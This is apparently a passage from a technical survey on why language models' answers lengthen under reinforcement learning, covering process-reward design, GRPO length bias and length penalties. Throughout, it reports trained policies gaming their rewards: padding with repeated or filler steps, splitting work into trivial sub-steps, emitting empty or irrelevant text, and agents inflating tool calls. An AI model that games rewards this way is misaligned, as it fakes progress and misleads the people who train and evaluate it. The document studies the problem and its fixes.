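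| Reward per token, c | q | Mean length of the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.0005 | 0.99496 | about 199 |
| 0.001 | 0.99995 | about 20,000 |
| 0.00101 | 1.00005 | no finite optimum |

The KL penalty also grows with length, so the outcome depends on whether the reward or the penalty grows faster. A policy that never stops adds −log 0.99, or about 0.01005, of divergence per token, which is 0.001005 after multiplying by β. Any reward per token above that amount outweighs the penalty at every length. A developer who raised the reward in small steps would see responses lengthen modestly at first and then suddenly reach the token limit.

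Suppose instead that the reward rises with length up to 500 tokens and then stays flat. Each token beyond 500 multiplies the probability by 0.99, as in the reference model. Responses that pass 500 tokens therefore continue for another 100 on average, however small β is.

The same calculation applies to filler steps. If the reference model would write one more filler step with probability p, and the step scores s, the optimum is finite only if p × exp(s/β) is below 1. With β = 0.1, growth has no limit once p reaches about 13.5% for a score of 0.2, or about 0.012% for a score of 0.9. After repeating a line several times, language models often give another repetition a high probability, which may be why the penalty was too weak in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

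Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general result that depends on how rare high rewards are under the reference model. If the rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, a policy can reach any average reward with almost no KL divergence by occasionally producing an extreme response. If the rewards are light-tailed, a cap on the divergence also caps the average reward. The stopping example is light-tailed, so holding the divergence at a fixed value, as some developers do by adjusting β during training, would keep its mean length finite even where a constant β would not. Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, but these models scored whole responses rather than summing rewards over steps.

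### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues repaired the reward itself. Their first method, Clip, chooses a threshold η and replaces each step's score s with

min(s − η, 0)

A step that scores above the threshold η earns nothing, and a step that scores below it loses reward, so adding steps can't raise the total. With η = 0.5, for example, a good step scored 0.9 earns 0 and a filler step scored 0.2 earns −0.3. Clip does create a slight incentive to write very few steps, because that also avoids losses, but such a short response will rarely earn the reward of 5 for a correct answer.

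Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next one. The second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets zero, since the check of the final answer already covers it. For a response with K steps the rewards add up to

(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + … + (s_{K−2} − s_{K−1}) + s_{K−1} = s₁

The rewards add up to the first step's score, because each later score that enters the sum is added once and subtracted once. Suppose five steps score 0.98, 0.97, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.13. Their rewards are 0.01, 0.77, 0.08, 0.12 and 0, which add up to 0.98. Adding a hundred filler steps to the end would not change that total.

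The later scores still affect training, because PPO credits a step only with the reward that arrives from that step onward. For step k, the same cancellation leaves s_k plus the reward for a correct answer, so each step gets credit for its own score and no bonus for the steps that follow. Delta alone leaves a small incentive to continue, because any step except the last keeps a positive score. Applying Clip before Delta removes this incentive.

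| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Correctness only | 30.6% |
| Correctness and summed step scores | 11.2% after one pass |
| Correctness and standardised step scores | 29.7% after two passes, 12.4% after five |
| Correctness and Clip | 30.3% |
| Correctness and Delta | 30.7% |
| Correctness, Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

Both repairs prevented the collapse, but the step scores then added little. Compared with training on correctness alone, using Clip and Delta together raised results by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points for five of six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and lowered them by 0.4 points for the sixth. These figures are for greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token. The gains were mostly larger with sampled answers, reaching 1.8 points for two models.

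### Why penalties and averages can still favour repetition

A simpler approach is to subtract a penalty for every step. Gao and colleagues describe their length penalty as constant per step, but their formula makes it grow with the step's position. In either version, a step that scores more than its penalty still raises the total. A constant penalty of 0.3 would remove the gain from filler scored 0.2, but each repetition of a sound step scored 0.95 would still add 0.65. A penalty high enough to prevent that would also make nearly every useful step lower the total.

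Length normalisation divides the sum of the step scores by the number of steps, which gives the average score. The average can't exceed 1, but repetition can still raise it. Suppose three steps score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.95, with an average of 0.75. Repeating the last step ten more times raises the average to 0.90. Gao and colleagues tested this by repeating a reference solution's final sentence, which stated the answer. After enough repetitions, the padded version scored higher than the original under both the length penalty and length normalisation.

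Trained policies have also exploited rewards that average step scores. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a reward that gave 40% of its weight to the average correctness of the steps and 60% to a verdict on the whole solution. Models learned to break simple operations into many tiny sub-steps, each easy to get right. The training reward climbed steadily, but this design had the lowest test accuracy of those compared. In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026), on medical exam questions, the average step score approached its maximum of 1 while accuracy fell 0.9 points below the untrained model's. Extra good steps had diluted the bad ones, so the policy could raise its reward without correcting its weakest reasoning.

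### Replacing the sum with a minimum

A reward based on the lowest step score can't be diluted in this way, because an added step either leaves the reward unchanged or lowers it. In the medical experiment, switching from the average to the minimum kept accuracy above the untrained model's.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, built a training method on this idea. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score as its return, and later steps receive zero. To implement this, they multiply each score r_i by a weight

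exp(−r_i / T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j / T)

and leave the rest of the training code as it was. With T = 0.1, scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 give a weighted sum of about 0.202, which is almost exactly the minimum.

They compared the two forms on a 7-billion-parameter maths model that averaged 39.5% over five benchmarks before training. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and the average had fallen to about 30% by step 80. The policy had learned to write preliminary thinking, which the process reward model scored highly, and to leave out the solution, because high-scoring steps could earn more than a solution that risked mistakes. A similar incentive led to padded responses in Gao and colleagues' experiment, but not in this one. With the minimum, the best saved version averaged 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from training on correctness alone. When they also checked the final answer on a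 tenth of the problems, the average reached 53.3%.

The minimum delayed exploitation but did not end it. In the run that used only the process reward model, the reward rose and correctness fell sharply at step 270. The policy had begun to answer with irrelevant phrases such as "Happy Birthday" or with nothing at all. The process reward model processes text from left to right, so its score for such an opening does not take into account that no solution follows. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports similar empty or nonsensical responses after training on step scores alone. A process reward can therefore shrink responses to almost nothing as well as lengthen them.

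The number of steps can also fall while the number of tokens rises. Cheng and colleagues tried a version that subtracted an average score at every step, which penalised responses with many steps. The policy ended up writing a single step with a very large number of tokens.

Even with the minimum and some checked answers, a run with doubled process rewards collapsed. For 360 training steps, all the long, repetitive responses were wrong. Then a few reached the right answer and earned the correctness reward, and within five updates the model's accuracy dropped sharply. Detecting such responses and scoring them as failures helped little, because the policy learned kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

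*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) ties each step's reward to the final result. This made training less prone to a failure seen with two ordinary kinds of process reward, in which the reward rose quickly while the output became repetitive and accuracy declined.

### Agents that take extra turns

An agent can lengthen its trajectory by making more tool calls as well as by writing more text. *ASTRA* (2026) trained tool-using agents on jobs with several sub-tasks. When the reward was only recall, the share of sub-tasks solved, the number of turns exploded and training collapsed. This reward was bounded, since recall can't exceed 1, but it didn't penalize extra calls, and each one might solve another sub-task. The training objective also had no KL penalty to restrain the agent.

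Rewarding only precision, the number of sub-tasks solved per tool call, had the opposite effect. The agents made very few calls, and training again collapsed. The combination that worked was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two. For n sub-tasks, of which the agent solves m with c calls, it simplifies to

2m / (n + c)

An agent that solves all four sub-tasks with four calls scores 1. If it uses twelve calls, its recall is still 1, but its score drops to 0.5. Unlike a flat penalty per call, this formula still rewards an extra call that solves a sub-task. Solving three sub-tasks with three calls scores 0.86, and a fourth successful call raises the score to 1.

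The number of turns can also grow when per-turn scores are not summed. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. A language model scored every turn, and the algorithm compared that score with those from other attempts at the same turn number, so an extra turn added no reward by itself. Still, agents trained with a fixed weight on these scores averaged 82.4 turns and 165.8 tool calls per task, against 45.1 and 52.2 for agents trained on the result alone. They also ran out of budget in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3%, and had a lower overall task score (0.334 against 0.413).

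Zhao and colleagues suggest that the turn scores encouraged useful habits, such as inspecting the footage and correcting mistakes, which the agents later overdid until too little budget remained to finish. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30, out of 50, cut the share of unfinished attempts to 6.2% and raised the task score to 0.447, which fits this explanation. These agents took fewer turns than those with the fixed weight but reasoned longer within each turn, so at least some of the extra text may have been useful.

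Discounting limits how large summed rewards can grow. It multiplies a reward by a factor γ for each turn of delay, so with γ = 0.95 an endless run of filler steps that earn 0.2 each adds up to at most 0.2 / 0.05 = 4. *ProCredit* (2026) describes the effect on agents as a "length tax". A turn that changes nothing delays every later reward, so those rewards count 5% less toward the value of earlier turns. In its training runs, discounting shortened trajectories at all three levels of task difficulty. But discounting also penalizes turns that do useful work, and with γ = 1 the penalty disappears.

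Rewards for particular actions carry a similar risk. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer trajectories or delayed endings, while a one-off bonus for reaching a milestone doesn't accumulate. *HarnessMDP* (2026) shows that rewarding an agent directly for checking or revising its work can make unnecessary checks and revisions part of the best strategy. It is safer to reward the change in some measure of the agent's state, an approach both papers trace to a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues. These changes cancel as Delta's differences do. If the measure also returns to a fixed value at the end, the added reward doesn't change the best strategy.

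*Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) applies this to computing tasks that take an agent many turns. It generates each task from a hidden, complete solution, so a program can score progress from 0 to 1. If progress goes from 0 to 0.3, back to 0.2 and then up to 0.7, the changes are +0.3, −0.1 and +0.5, which add up to 0.7. Idle turns earn nothing, and neither does undoing work and redoing it. The total depends only on progress at the end, whereas Delta's depends only on the score of the first step. The agent receives a quarter of this total, plus 1 if it submits a solution that passes, so no failed attempt can earn as much as a successful one.

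Removing the gain from extra turns doesn't ensure that an agent stops. Hu and colleagues describe eight attempts by a trained model to build a data warehouse. In two, the model submitted incomplete work. In five, it ran out of context, the amount of text it can handle at once. In the eighth, it completed the warehouse but never submitted it, so it received the full progress reward and nothing for passing.

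## Why do answers grow when the reward checks only the final result?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek's 2025 language model, wrote longer and longer answers as training went on. DeepSeek used GRPO to train it from a base model, which had only learned to continue text. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed a set format. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that average length and performance rose together, and that the model began to reconsider its earlier steps with phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively".

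A correct answer earns the same reward whether it takes 100 tokens or 10,000, so the reward alone doesn't explain why answers grow. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's explanation that the model was learning to solve harder problems by using more "thinking time". A rival explanation is that the loss function, which the training code minimises, treats tokens in long and short answers differently.

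Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found reasons to doubt DeepSeek's reading. They gave 500 maths problems to R1-Zero and its base model. The base model already wrote things like "Aha" and "wait", though R1-Zero did so more often. On nearly half of the questions where they compared R1-Zero's responses with and without such self-reflection, the responses with it were no more accurate.

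### Division by length in GRPO

Because GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, each token enters the update with a weight of

advantage / number of tokens in the response

| Response | Advantage | Tokens | Weight of each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and wrong | −1 | 100 | −0.01 |
| Long and wrong | −1 | 1,000 | −0.001 |
| Short and correct | +1 | 100 | +0.01 |
| Long and correct | +1 | 1,000 | +0.001 |

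GRPO penalizes each token of a wrong answer by 0.01 if the answer is 100 tokens long, but by only 0.001 if it is 1,000 tokens long. Liu and colleagues conclude that GRPO trains a model to write short correct answers and long wrong ones.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that this argument accounts only for the divisor. A longer response also has more tokens, so the weights of a wrong answer total −1 at either length. They argue instead that a negative advantage lowers the probability of the token that ended the response, which makes the model more likely to continue at that point. But their proof holds the earlier tokens fixed, and a negative advantage makes those less probable too.

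A response contains many tokens that continue the text and one that ends it. *Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the push on length by adding up the weights of the continuing tokens and subtracting those of the end tokens. Suppose a group has two correct responses of 500 tokens and two wrong ones of 1,000, with advantages of +1 and −1. If every token counts equally, the correct responses contribute about +1,000 and the wrong ones about −2,000, which is a strong push towards shorter answers. If each response is first divided by its length, the contributions are +2 and −2, and the push almost disappears.

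On this estimate, the division removes a pressure to be brief that long failures would otherwise create, but it doesn't favour length by itself. The estimate is rough because stopping isn't a realistic option at most points in a response.

Han and colleagues use GRPO with the averaging rule from its variant DAPO, which averages over all tokens in a group and gives each token equal weight. They show that GRPO with this rule lengthens answers only when the correct responses in a group are longer than the wrong ones. The responses in a group all answer the same question, so a tendency to write more on harder questions doesn't affect the comparison.

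### Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of the answer's own length. With a constant of 1,000, each token of a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 receives a penalty of 0.001, whether the answer has 100 tokens or 1,000.

Dr. GRPO also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. With eight responses, the standard deviation is 0.5 if four are correct but only 0.33 if one is. GRPO therefore multiplies reward differences by 2 in the first case and by about 3 in the second.

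GRPO and Dr. GRPO were each used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under both algorithms, responses at first lengthened as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, responses kept growing under GRPO but did not grow out of control under Dr. GRPO. On five maths benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers, and its accuracy was about the same. The result was similar for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had first had extra training on mathematical text. GRPO raised both its accuracy and the length of its responses, but much of the added length disappeared under Dr. GRPO, which suggests that the growth did not come entirely from the model learning to reason at length.

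These runs changed both divisions at once, so they don't isolate the effect of length. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* provides separate support. In its experiments with a small Qwen3 base model, wrong answers came out longer than correct ones when the loss was averaged over each response. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the correction makes the updates noisier.

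Division by length could also explain why other teams saw answers grow under PPO. PPO's formula contains no such division, but Liu and colleagues inspected five open-source implementations, and all five averaged the loss over the response. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pre-training, where averaging is harmless because the code packs text into blocks of a fixed size.

### The parallel account for PPO

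When the checker scores only the final answer, PPO's second network, the value network, usually makes its main prediction error at the last token. Call this error R, the actual reward minus the last prediction. PPO passes R back to earlier tokens, multiplying it by λ (lambda) for each token of distance. With the usual λ = 0.95, a token 50 places before the end receives about 8% of R, and one 100 places before receives 0.6%.

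Over a long response these shares add up to R / (1 − λ), or 20R. Dividing by the number of tokens T gives the average advantage:

R / (T × (1 − λ))

Suppose a wrong answer earns −0.5 and the value network had predicted 0, so R = −0.5. The average advantage per token is then about −0.1 for a 100-token response and −0.01 for a 1,000-token one. If every attempt fails, the update makes all of them less likely, but it affects the long ones least, so they become more likely relative to the short ones. When R is positive, the update favors short responses instead.

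With λ = 1, every token receives the whole of R and the average is −0.5 at any length. This removes the preference for long failures, but it also lets small errors in the value network's other predictions accumulate over the response. Fatemi and colleagues recommend keeping λ below 1 because training with λ = 1 was slow or unstable in their experiments.

Their theorem assumes that the code averages the loss over the response, a practice Liu and colleagues criticise. Without the averaging, the shares would total about −10 for a wrong answer of either length, and the long one would have no advantage. The two accounts therefore overlap more than their dispute suggests. The push also depends on an imperfect value network, because R would be zero if the network predicted every failure exactly. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the predictions settle between zero and the true reward, so some error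 remains.

Researchers tested this account by using PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it had never solved in many attempts. Every response earned a reward of −0.5, yet the responses grew longer, and the loss fell as they did. This is the clearest evidence that answers can grow without the model learning to reason, because it had no correct answers to learn from.

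With GRPO, however, responses to four such problems shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. No group contained a success, so every advantage was zero and only the KL penalty still acted on the model. The responses probably shrank because shorter ones incur a smaller penalty.

Problems that the model sometimes solves should shorten its answers, and they did. Fatemi and colleagues used three sets of four competition problems, with initial success rates between 16% and 37.5%. Accuracy rose and length fell on all three sets, under both PPO and GRPO. In another experiment they trained two reasoning models with PPO on just eight maths problems, with no penalty for length:

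| | 1.5B model, before → after | 7B model, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, four benchmarks | 6,848 → 3,119 | 5,249 → 3,149 |
| Accuracy on MATH-500 | 84.2% → 81.0% | 92.9% → 90.3% |
| Accuracy on AIME 2024 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 53.3% → 51.7% |
| Accuracy on AMC 2023 | 70.6% → 69.4% | 89.4% → 88.1% |
| Accuracy on MMLU-STEM | 40.6% → 53.1% | 50.7% → 58.1% |

Fatemi and colleagues stress that average accuracy rose slightly. All of that gain came from MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions, while accuracy fell by one to three points on each maths benchmark. Most of the text the models dropped was evidently unnecessary, but some of it may have been needed.

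### Why answers sometimes shrink

Rewarding only the final result doesn't always lengthen answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses under ordinary GRPO shrank almost to nothing, because the model could earn the reward without writing out any reasoning. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* reports that responses also got shorter for two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and suggests that shorter responses were more likely to finish within the token limit.

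The algorithm can also cause shrinkage. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a relative of GRPO, limits each update by whole responses instead of single tokens. It computes one ratio for the response,

(π(y | x) / π_old(y | x))^(1/T)

where π_old is the policy that sampled the response and T is its length in tokens. Once this ratio passes the margin, the entire response drops out of the update. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model for questions about images with GRPO and with GSPO, and kept everything else the same. Its responses grew under GRPO and shrank steadily under GSPO.

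Their explanation starts from the same division by length, which GSPO retains. Developers usually set a tighter margin for lowering a response's probability (0.002 in these runs) than for raising it (0.0025), so more wrong responses than correct ones drop out of the update. Correct responses then dominate it, and the division by length favours the shorter ones. They argue that correct and wrong responses roughly balance in GRPO, so the bias matters little there. Liu, Chen and colleagues consider it more serious.

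The training questions also affected response length. When Liu, Yin and colleagues added maths problems that needed more complex reasoning, responses grew even under GSPO.

Their correction, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division:

| | GSPO | LUSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, 7B text model | 2,611 | 3,940 |
| Average accuracy, four maths benchmarks | 37.3% | 41.3% |
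| Average tokens, 30B text model | 6,757 | 11,014 |
| Average accuracy, AIME 2024 and 2025 | 68.0% | 80.0% |

Removing the division by length shortened wrong answers in the Dr. GRPO experiments but lengthened answers here. These results are compatible because the division weakens the effect of each token in a long response, whether that effect is positive or negative. It therefore reduces the penalty on long answers when failures drive the update, and their reward when successes drive it.

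### When longer answers are what the model needs to learn

A model can also lengthen its answers because its long answers are the correct ones. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, analyse a task in which this happens for a known reason. The model has to give the product of a list of numbers, each +1 or −1. A fraction p of its pre-training examples are long and show the running product after each number, and the rest give only the answer.

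Multiplying numbers one at a time is easy to learn, but computing the product of 50 numbers in a single step is extremely hard. During pre-training, the model therefore learns to give correct long answers, which multiply step by step, but it guesses in short answers and is right half the time. It writes long answers with probability p, which is how often they occur in the data.

If the model always picks its most probable next token, it writes short answers whenever p is below one third. The first token of a long answer is a copy of the first number, and half of all short answers match it. After that token, stopping has weight (1 − p)/2 and continuing has weight p, which are equal at p = 1/3. With p = 0.25, the model stops there, and its accuracy is no better than a coin toss.

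Now suppose a simple form of reinforcement learning keeps the correct responses and trains the model to imitate them. It keeps all the long responses but only half of the short ones, so the odds of a long response double with each round:

p_new = 2p / (1 + p)

After one round, p rises from 0.25 to 0.40, then to 0.57 and 0.73 in the next two. Once p passes one third, which happens in the first round, the model writes long answers and gets them right. If only 1% of the examples were long, p would pass one third after six rounds. Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model. In their experiments with small transformers, the kind of network that language models use, answers grew from 1 token to 50 as accuracy rose to 100%.

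This growth can't come from penalizing long wrong answers too lightly, because the method discards wrong answers. GRPO produced the same pattern, and did so again with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that Tsilivis and colleagues had first fine-tuned on school maths problems, only 5% of which came with worked reasoning. Under GRPO, the model quickly became as accurate as one fine-tuned with reasoning on every problem, while its answers grew longer.

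A length penalty can block this kind of learning. Tsilivis and colleagues added medium-length examples that skipped about half the steps, and pre-trained a model on lists of 15 numbers with 10% long and 10% medium examples. They then applied reinforcement learning to an early version of the model (5,000 pre-training updates) and a late one (50,000). Without a penalty, both versions became fully accurate. The early one wrote almost only long answers, while the late one mixed long and medium ones.

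A repeat of the experiment subtracted 0.4 × length / 15 from the reward. The late version became accurate and brief. The early version failed to learn the task because it had not yet learned the medium form, and the penalty discouraged the only form it could get right.

Unlike real problems, this task guarantees that long answers are better. Even so, when reinforcement learning began too early in pre-training, answers sometimes grew longer without the model learning to solve the task.

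### How much each account explains

Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed to the growth of R1-Zero's answers, but Liu, Chen and colleagues report the answers' average lengths. Correct answers averaged 621 characters from the base model and 4,965 from R1-Zero, while wrong answers went from 1,039 to 8,206. Both grew about eightfold, but a bias that penalises long wrong answers less and rewards short correct answers more should have lengthened wrong answers by a larger factor. This suggests that the bias was not the main cause. The evidence is weak because R1-Zero solved many problems that the base model had failed, so the averages cover different problems before and after. The bias may also have lengthened correct answers, since a model that can't predict which answers will be wrong may write longer answers in general.

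The smaller experiments separate the causes more firmly. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by length, still produced longer answers while the reward was rising, so that division can't explain this growth. It can explain much of the length GRPO added after the reward's rise slowed, and the extra length of wrong answers. The PPO explanation applies best to problems that a model keeps failing, which are common early in training and in difficult question sets.

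Growth in length is useful only if a model's longer answers to a question are correct more often than its shorter ones. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) rewarded models directly for longer responses, and the responses grew substantially while accuracy hardly changed.

A more accurate checker would not have prevented the unwanted growth in these experiments. With the same checker and the same questions, answers grew under GRPO and shrank under GSPO. Adding 0.5 to every score would not change how the reward ranks answers. But in the PPO experiment on unsolvable problems, it would have raised the score for failure from −0.5 to 0 and removed most of the pressure toward longer answers, because a value network that starts near zero would have had almost no error to correct.

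A reward that checks only the final result gives a long correct answer the same score as a short one, so it neither encourages nor discourages useless text. The growth therefore differs from the kind produced by a biased reward model or a sum of step scores, where a longer answer earns more.

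## Do length caps and length penalties stop the growth, and at what cost?

Length caps and length penalties shorten a model's answers, often by half or more. They reduce accuracy only slightly on easy problems. On hard problems, where a model may need many thousands of tokens to find the answer, they can undo most of the improvement from training. The results depend heavily on how the training code treats answers that run too long, and on whether it rewards wrong answers for being short.

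### What a cap leaves in place

Every training run caps the length of answers, because generation has to stop somewhere. The cap doesn't change why answers grow, so if longer answers still score better, the policy will tend to lengthen them until they approach the cap. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, the legal and financial answers ended up just under their cap.

Responses can also grow to fill a cap without any rise in reward. The small model in *Reasoning Under 1 Billion* that stopped ending its responses had a limit of 200 tokens and an extra reward that varied with response length along a cosine curve. It hit the limit early in training, and none of the rewards went up. Rewards of this kind usually favour short correct answers, but they also penalise long wrong answers less than short ones. This may explain the growth, since a model that fails most problems, as this one did, can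 reduce its penalty by writing more.

### Answers that run past the limit

A response that hits the length limit is usually cut off before its final answer, so the checker scores it as wrong. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced the GRPO variant of that name, warns that this makes the reward noisy, because the reasoning may have been sound. Suppose the limit is 8,000 tokens and two responses follow the same correct argument. One finishes after 7,900 tokens and gets a reward of 1, while the other would need 8,100 and gets 0. The update then makes the first more probable and the second less probable, although their text is nearly the same.

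DAPO offers two alternatives. One is to leave cut-off responses out of the update altogether. This removes the noise, but it also removes the only cost of running over. The other is to lower the reward gradually as a response nears the limit. With a limit of M tokens and a penalty zone covering the last C tokens before it, a response of ℓ tokens loses

- 0 if ℓ ≤ M − C
- (ℓ − (M − C)) / C if M − C < ℓ ≤ M
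- 1 if ℓ > M

*ReSPO* (2026) used a penalty of this form with M = 8,192 and C = 4,096. Before the penalty, correct answers scored 1 and wrong ones −1. A correct answer of 6,144 tokens therefore ended up with 0.5, and one at the 8,192-token limit with 0, which is still more than the −1 for a short wrong answer. If wrong answers scored 0 instead, a correct answer at the limit would score no more than an immediate wrong guess.

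*VL Norm* (2025) later compared the two alternatives on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Of the methods compared, leaving out cut-off responses produced the longest answers and the gradual penalty the shortest, but neither improved accuracy. The researchers think the gradual penalty kept the model from exploring longer attempts. The comparison used only one task and one 3-billion-parameter model, so the result may not carry over to competition maths.

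### The cost on hard problems

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* measured the downside of a tight length limit. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO, then repeated the training with no reward for answers over a set length, even correct ones. They tested both versions after 800 updates.

| Threshold | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens |
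|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| 8,000 tokens | 34.8% | 6,684 | 87.6% | 2,918 |
| 4,000 tokens | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 |

On MATH-500, the 4,000-token threshold shortened responses by three quarters and lowered the score by less than one percentage point. On the harder AIME problems, it lowered the score by 8.5 points. The model had scored 30.0% on AIME before training, so this drop erased most of the gain from training.

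The way GRPO calculates updates may explain this. On a hard problem, the few correct responses in a group may all be long. A length threshold then scores them as failures, so every response in the group has the same score and the model learns nothing about that problem from the update.

A cap can reverse the growth if the model's answers start out longer than the cap. In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model whose answers averaged 5,176 tokens, using ordinary GRPO with a limit of 4,000 tokens and no length penalty. When they tested it afterwards with a limit of 32,000, its answers averaged 3,484 tokens, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 had dropped from 38.8% to 29.6%. Raising the limit can have the opposite effect. AceReason-Nemotron's answers grew longer and more accurate when its developers doubled the limit.

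### Penalties tied to a stated length

A length penalty also changes the scores of answers that fit under the cap. Most designs add a length term to the task reward, and in early RLHF trials several of these penalties kept the reward from rising at all.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, state the desired number of tokens in the prompt and train the model to hit it. The stricter version, L1-Exact, uses

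reward = R − λ × |ℓ − ℓ_target|

where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.0005, a correct answer that misses its target by 400 tokens scores 0.8, whether it is too long or too short. L1-Max treats the stated number as a ceiling instead of a target.

At least one released model, HyperCLOVA X THINK, was trained with both L1-Exact and L1-Max. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the developers appended an instruction to think for at most N tokens, with N drawn from five values between 1,024 and 16,384. They trained with L1-Exact for about 300 steps to teach the model to control its length, then with L1-Max for about 100 steps to teach it to use fewer tokens where it could.

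Training a model to hit an exact length can lengthen its answers to easy problems. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, DeepScaleR's answers originally averaged 3,019 tokens on MATH and 8,140 on the harder AIME. After training with L1-Exact, the averages were 3,734 and 4,138. The model used almost the same length for both benchmarks, which was too long for MATH and perhaps too short for AIME.

### Penalties relative to other answers

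Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, avoids a fixed target by comparing each response with the others for the same prompt. As *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* gives the formula, it starts from

b = 0.5 − (ℓ − ℓ_min) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_min)

where ℓ_min and ℓ_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. A correct response has b added to its reward, so the shortest can gain 0.5 and the longest can lose 0.5. A wrong response receives b only when b is negative. It can lose reward by being long but can't earn a bonus by being short.

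Under this penalty, a wrong response can still score better than other wrong responses. If every response in a group is wrong, the long ones lose up to 0.5 and the short ones lose nothing, so GRPO gives the short ones a positive advantage. When the researchers tried the penalty in their own setup, training collapsed, and they blame the part that applies to wrong answers. Moonshot AI evidently made some form of it work, so the collapse doesn't show that the design always fails.

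Other designs apply the penalty only if the answer is correct. A widely used one, by Arora and Zanette, is

reward = R × (1 − α × σ((ℓ − mean) / sd))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in DPO. The mean and standard deviation are those of the correct responses to the same prompt, as *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* describes the method. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0 at any length. A similar method, LC-R1, gives each correct answer a bonus of 1 − ℓ/ℓ_max.

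Dividing by the standard deviation can make the penalty for a small difference in length as large as the penalty for a big one. Suppose a model solves an easy problem twice, in 100 and 104 tokens. The standard deviation is 2, so the two answers are one standard deviation below and above the mean. Two solutions to a hard problem, with 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, are also one standard deviation below and above their mean, so the penalty for 4 extra tokens on the easy problem is the same as for 4,000 on the hard one.

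A model trained this way should compress easy answers too much and hard ones too little, and in one experiment it did. With Arora and Zanette's penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* kept its AIME accuracy at about 41%, with answers of roughly 10,000 tokens. Its MATH-500 accuracy fell to 76.0% with a weak penalty and to 60.5% with a stronger one. When asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, it wrote one garbled line of working and gave the wrong answer, −2i. The loss was smaller when Liu and colleagues tested the same design on DeepScaleR, where accuracy on MATH fell by four points, to 82.0%.

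### Adding a penalty or multiplying by one

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* argues that an added penalty gives the policy a second way to earn reward, separate from solving the problem. Its alternative, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

reward = R × 1 / (1 + α × ℓ / ℓ_mean)

where ℓ_mean is the average length in the group. Suppose four responses to a problem average 4,000 tokens, and two of them are correct. The table compares an added penalty of 0.2 per thousand tokens with GR3 at α = 0.33, the value that the researchers used for maths.

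| Response | Reward, added penalty | Advantage | Reward, GR3 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 0.60 | +1.19 | 0.86 | +1.23 |
| Correct, 6,000 tokens | −0.20 | +0.13 | 0.67 | +0.74 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −0.10 | +0.26 | 0 | −0.98 |
| Wrong, 7,500 tokens | −1.50 | −1.58 | 0 | −0.98 |

With the added penalty, the short wrong answer has a positive advantage, larger than that of the long correct one, so training would make quick wrong guesses more likely. GR3 also gives the shorter of the two correct answers a higher reward, but it multiplies the reward by a length factor, so wrong answers get zero whatever their length.

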